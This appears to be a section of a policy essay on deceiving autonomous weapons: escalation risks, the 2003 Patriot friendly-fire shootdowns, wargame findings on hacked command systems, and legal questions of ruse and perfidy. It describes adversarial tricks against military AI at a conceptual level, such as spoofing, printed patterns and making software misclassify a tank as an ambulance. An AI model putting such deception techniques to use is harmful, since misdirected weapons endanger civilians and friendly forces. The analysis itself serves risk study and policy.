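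| More spending eventually helps users | Deceivers find fewer usable flaws as both sides search harder | New flaws appear as fast as users fix old ones |

A count of deceived weapons would not settle which side is more exposed. If Russia lost 100 drones to spoofing and Ukraine lost 50, Russia might have worse receivers, or it might have launched more drones. Even the percentage lost would not show how much each army needed those drones.

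Comparing Russia with Ukraine also leaves too many explanations open, because Russia is richer, has more drones in the air over enemy cities and may care less about where they land. A better test would compare units within one army that fly the same drone against the same jamming. If units with artillery or fibre-optic drones completed many more missions after a failure than units without them, that would be good evidence for the dependence argument. If the two groups did equally well but units with more engineers recovered sooner, the resources argument would be stronger.

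## Accidents, escalation and the law of deceiving machines

Whichever side is more exposed, a deceived weapon can hurt both by starting a fight that neither wanted. Scholars distinguish three kinds of escalation. It is deliberate when leaders choose it, inadvertent when they act on purpose but provoke a reaction they did not intend or foresee, and accidental when a weapon fires without anyone meaning it to.

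### From a wrong strike to a wider war

Suppose a warship's automated defence system mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and sinks it. The government of the boat's home country does not know whether the warship's captain ordered the strike, the software failed or someone deceived the system. The public there wants a response before investigators have an answer. Meanwhile, the warship's navy discovers that the system was deceived and wonders which of its other weapons would fail. If it expects war, it may decide to use them while they still work.

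Parts of this sequence have happened, but there is no public case of a war widening this way from start to finish.

| Step | What has happened | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strike | Air defences shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and interference probably sent armed drones into the Baltic states in 2026 | A deceived weapon choosing and killing the wrong people |
| Doubt about intent | Investigators failed to establish who had diverted a drone | A government mistaking a deceived weapon for a deliberate attack |
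| Pressure to respond | Governments made threats, and a pilot fired on a friendly battery | A state retaliating against another over such a strike |
| Fear for one's own systems | The US Air Force restricted its own side's Patriot batteries | A state striking first because it distrusts its weapons |

Either of the last two steps can lead to a wider war without the other. A government can retaliate for a mistaken strike while still trusting its own weapons, and it can stop trusting them before anyone has died.

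Hoffman and Kim describe similar routes to escalation in a report on AI that helps leaders make decisions, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Interfering with an enemy's AI could cause failures that the deceiver did not foresee and lead to accidental escalation. An insecure system could feed leaders false information, which could lead them to escalate inadvertently. Leaders who already expect war might escalate deliberately if they discover that someone has compromised their AI. In peacetime, the same discovery would probably lead to an investigation and a repair. Hoffman and Kim present these as scenarios, not forecasts.

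The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that adversarial attacks make military AI less predictable, because people cannot easily foresee when an attack will work or what the machine will then do. He compares the danger to stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. Armies also want to send robots where soldiers would be in most danger, often on ground the enemy controls.

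The outdoor tests of printed patterns give Danks mixed support. The patterns often failed, but so inconsistently that the deceiver could not have predicted the results. A deceiver who cannot predict a trick's effect cannot judge how far it might escalate a crisis.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect instability even from autonomous weapons that work perfectly. If machines replace soldiers, fewer of the attacker's own people die, so its leaders face less political opposition to starting a war. Rival powers would then fight more small conflicts, any of which could grow. Better software would make this worse, because more capable weapons can replace more soldiers.

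More small conflicts would also mean more chances for a deceived weapon to hit the wrong target. But by the same reasoning, each incident may be less likely to escalate, because a government that loses a drone faces less pressure to retaliate than one that loses a crew. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the weapon hits, since a drone that kills fishermen causes the same anger as a crewed attack, while one that crashes in a field does little harm.

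### Three Patriot incidents in Iraq

Automated weapons can also hit the wrong target when nobody is deceiving them. The American Patriot system uses radar and software to detect and classify approaching objects, and in its automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a third battery.

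The first victim was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), several failures had to coincide:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them.
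- The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal that asks whether it is a friend, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the crew.
- The battery did not have the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
- Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules and fired.

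After that, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could recheck the target before firing. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile it fired found a US Navy F-18 instead.

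In the other incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery but injured no one. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot might have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. This is the clearest observed case of a machine's apparent error drawing fire, though both forces were on the same side.

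The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that the Patriots rarely had a real target. They engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in a month when allied aircraft flew 41,000 missions. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so more than four in five alarms would have been false.

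The Patriots did far better than that, shooting down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Yet two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, killed friendly airmen. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a weapon needs an extremely low error rate, and even a small rise in errors can do great harm, whether a fault or a deceiver causes it.

### Telling a fault from a deception

No enemy caused the interference that created the false missile track, but a hostile transmitter could in principle have produced a similar track. An investigator who looked only at the launch could not have told whether an enemy was responsible.

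The 2003 investigators had about as much help as they could have hoped for. The British board had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and statements from both countries' personnel, and the British and American inquiries shared information openly. Even so, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the incidents' exact causes. Two hostile governments would share much less. Estonia's four-month inquiry into a crashed drone in 2025 stalled partly because the remaining evidence was in Russia.

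Ordinary malfunctions complicate attribution. A state that struck on purpose can blame a fault or an enemy's trick, and a state whose weapon really did malfunction may not be believed. The best evidence would often be the weapon's own record of what its sensors received. But publishing that record could reveal which methods of deception work, so even an innocent government has a reason to withhold it.

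Governments could make such explanations more believable by agreeing in advance on how to share them. CNAS (2021) explores confidence-building measures for military AI, such as standards for notifying other countries about AI systems, on the grounds that every country has an interest in avoiding an unintended war. CSET recommends restraint in operations against an opponent's AI where the risk of escalation is significant. An established communication channel might delay retaliation while investigators work, though neither measure would identify who carried out the deception.

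### Would a person catch the error in time?

Danks's main remedy is to keep people involved, because the tricks that fool software rarely fool people. A person wouldn't mistake a turtle for a rifle, as one image classifier did. But people can correct a machine's mistake only if they look at something other than the machine's conclusion. The crew that shot down the Tornado never saw the aircraft, just a symbol on a screen that meant "anti-radiation missile".

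Danks recognises this problem in intelligence work, where software sifts more data than people could examine. Some sensors process data themselves and may not keep the original image, and analysts may have no time to look at it even if it is kept. A deception could then reach a national leader as part of an apparently reliable report. He considers this more worrying than a direct attack on a weapon's decision-making.

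Time was also short in the Tornado case. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But a crew that waits may die if the missile is real. The army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms.

Hawley thinks that better training would help but not solve the problem. People are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over when it fails. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. In 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns, he wrote a paper warning the army about these problems.

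The army later changed its training and added checks on decisions to fire. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised.

Removing the automation would not remove the errors either. On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. A Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down all three by mistake while responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, though American officials had not publicly confirmed this. If the account is right, one pilot destroyed more friendly aircraft in a single incident than the Patriots did in the whole 2003 invasion. A person is most useful as a check when they have a separate source of information and enough time to use it, and a deceiver will try to strike when that person has neither.

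### What doubt does to decision-makers

A leader who doubts that a weapon will work may be less willing to start a war that depends on it, which counts against the theory that fear of compromise leads to a first strike. The US Air Force showed similar caution in 2003. After the second shootdown, it barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There were no more missiles to stop, but Hawley writes that the order effectively took the Patriots out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission.

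The best experimental evidence comes from a wargame about nuclear weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players form 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams learned that the enemy could probably disable their nuclear command system by hacking it, and some learned that they could do this to the enemy. The teams then dealt with two crises, the second of which began with an invasion.

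| What the team was told | Nuclear alert in first crisis | Nuclear use in second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the enemy is vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides are vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Only its own side is vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side is vulnerable | 28% | 0% |

Teams were more dangerous when they were overconfident about attacking the enemy's systems than when they doubted their own. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had a way to hack the enemy. Fear did not lead the vulnerable teams to strike first. In the group where only the team's own side was vulnerable, 60% of players in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons.

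These percentages come from few teams. If the four groups were about equal, each had about 29 teams, so 21% is six teams. Even if no team in a group used nuclear weapons, the true rate could still be about 10%, because at that rate all 29 teams would abstain about 5% of the time. The game is therefore evidence against a strong tendency to strike first, but it cannot rule out a weak one.

Some vulnerable teams also tried to get around the weakness by letting lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate even if the enemy had only attacked the command system. Fear of a compromised system can thus lead to more automation, and so to a greater chance of an accident.

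The players' caution may not carry over to deceived drones. Several held back because they thought their weapons would not launch, whereas a deceived weapon may fire at the wrong target. The layout of a military's networks probably also affects the risk of escalation. Schneider (2026) argues that a network with a few central command points gives an enemy a reason to escalate deliberately, while complex or entangled networks make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. If a drone fleet shared satellites with a country's nuclear forces, for example, an attempt to disrupt the drones could look like preparation for a much worse attack.

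A second wargame involves an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) split 214 national-security experts into 48 teams to advise an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. An American carrier group had a new AI defence system that could choose targets and fire by itself. Some teams were told that it assessed threats correctly 95–99% of the time, others 70–85%. The crew's training also varied.

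In the second part of the game, a destroyer using the system fired on Chinese militia boats and caused heavy casualties. China then called for calm in half of the scenarios and moved to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan in the rest. China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect.

This suggests that the politics of a crisis matter more than the quality of the machine that starts it. The evidence is limited, though. With about 24 teams in each group in a comparison, the researchers would have nearly a 50% chance of missing a true difference such as 30% of teams choosing an action in one group and 60% in the other.

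The game's designers also scripted the most important decision, which was how China would respond after the strike killed its citizens. China's leaders would have had to guess whether the strike was deliberate, whereas the players represented the country whose weapon had failed and knew it had not worked as intended. A better test would put players on China's side and vary what they knew about the cause of the strike.

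### Ruse or perfidy?

Deceiving an enemy in war is generally lawful. The main written rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The treaty permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule of war, and lists camouflage, decoys and misinformation as examples. A Gerbera decoy, a printed pattern that hides a tank, or a false satellite signal that makes a missile miss would normally be a ruse.

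Perfidy, a narrower and forbidden kind of deception, means making an enemy believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. Standard examples are pretending to surrender and pretending to be a civilian. The treaty forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. Soldiers who disguise themselves as civilians to get close and open fire therefore commit perfidy, but those who do it only to escape generally do not.

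Autonomous weapons make the rule against perfidy harder to apply. Suppose a pattern makes a weapon's software label an armoured vehicle as an ambulance, and the vehicle uses that protection to approach and kill the weapon's owners. On a literal reading, this is not perfidy, because no human believed the vehicle was an ambulance and so nobody's confidence was betrayed. On a broader reading, it is perfidy, because the army showed its confidence in the law when it programmed the weapon to spare ambulances. The broader reading seems better, because armies would otherwise have a reason to stop doing so.

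The treaty separately bans misuse of the red cross emblem, even if nobody dies as a result. Lawyers would have to decide whether this ban covers only the visible emblem or also a pattern that software classifies as a red cross but a person might not recognize as one.

### When a deception becomes an attack

The deceiver's legal duties also depend on whether the deception counts as an "attack", which the treaty defines as an act of violence against the enemy, in offence or in defence. Anyone who attacks must check that the target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A false signal is not violent in itself, but it can cause violence by redirecting a weapon.

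The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of cyber operations by legal experts, treats an operation as an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage property. Jonathan Kwik applied a similar idea to countermeasures against military AI in the International Review of the Red Cross in 2024. He proposed using foreseeable harm to decide when an attacker's legal responsibilities should pass from the weapon's user to the deceiver.

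On that approach, a pattern that only hides a tank would leave the responsibility with the user. A deceiver who takes control of a drone and steers it into a chosen building is clearly attacking that building. Spoofing over a city falls in between, because the deceiver wants the drone to miss but does not choose where it lands.

Suppose ten drones are heading for a fuel depot outside a town, and accurate strikes would kill one civilian in total on average. Spoofing saves the depot but gives each drone a 5% chance of hitting a house and killing four people. The expected number of civilian deaths rises from one to two (10 × 0.05 × 4). The defending commander must take constant care to spare civilians whether or not this spoofing is an attack. The treaty's explicit test for excessive harm, which weighs those deaths against the value of saving the depot, applies only if it is.

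Treating every foreseeable diversion as an attack could discourage defences that save lives. If the same drones were heading for a crowded power station where 20 people would die, spoofing them would be more humane, even though some would still hit houses. A sensible test would compare the harm caused by the deception with the harm expected without it, though a commander with a minute to decide can only estimate both.

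### Who answers for a diverted weapon?

The deceiver's responsibility does not remove that of the army using the weapon. An army that launches armed drones towards a city knows that the defenders will try to divert them, so it has to count the likely misses when it judges the harm to civilians. If Russia is programming drones to come down anywhere in Kyiv once they lose their signal, as the analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko believes, those attacks are indiscriminate, and the treaty forbids them whether or not Ukraine's jamming caused the loss of signal.

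Both sides may also have acted lawfully. A user might aim a reliable weapon at a real military target, and the defender might have good reason to expect the spoofed weapon to land in a field. If it hits a house instead, the laws of war may not require anyone to compensate the family. Under the treaty, a state owes compensation for breaking the rules, and an unlucky result does not by itself prove that it broke them.

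Criminal cases against individuals are harder still. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused intended the harm or knew it would follow, and an operator who trusted a deceived machine may have done neither. Prosecutors would also have to establish what caused the strike, often when the enemy holds the evidence. A country outside the war can complain to the weapon's user that its airspace was violated, but to hold the deceiver responsible, it first has to prove that the deceiver diverted the weapon.

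### Does obeying the rules put a side at a disadvantage?

A side that deceives enemy weapons loses little by obeying the law. Decoys, jamming and spoofing, the methods that have mattered most in Ukraine, are generally lawful. The deceiving side may have to move a transmitter away from housing or turn down a chance to steer a drone into a town, but it can still protect what the enemy is trying to hit.

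A law-abiding user is more vulnerable to some kinds of deception. If its weapons spare ambulances, an enemy can protect a tank by making the software mistake it for one. An army whose weapons fire on everything cannot be fooled in this way. The law forbids some versions of the trick, but an enemy may be willing to break the law. Each successful abuse also tempts the user to loosen its rules, which would endanger the wounded in real ambulances.

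But many of the precautions that protect civilians also protect an army's own forces. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the Tornado's crew without weakening the Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles. An army that ignores these precautions may react faster but shoot down more of its own aircraft.

Caution does the most harm when many missiles arrive at once. Hawley accepts that people could not keep up with such an attack and that a highly automated defence would be necessary. The treaty requires only precautions that are feasible at the time, and a commander can take some of them before the attack begins. It does not require a person to approve each shot. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would let a battery fire quickly elsewhere with less risk of hitting friendly aircraft.
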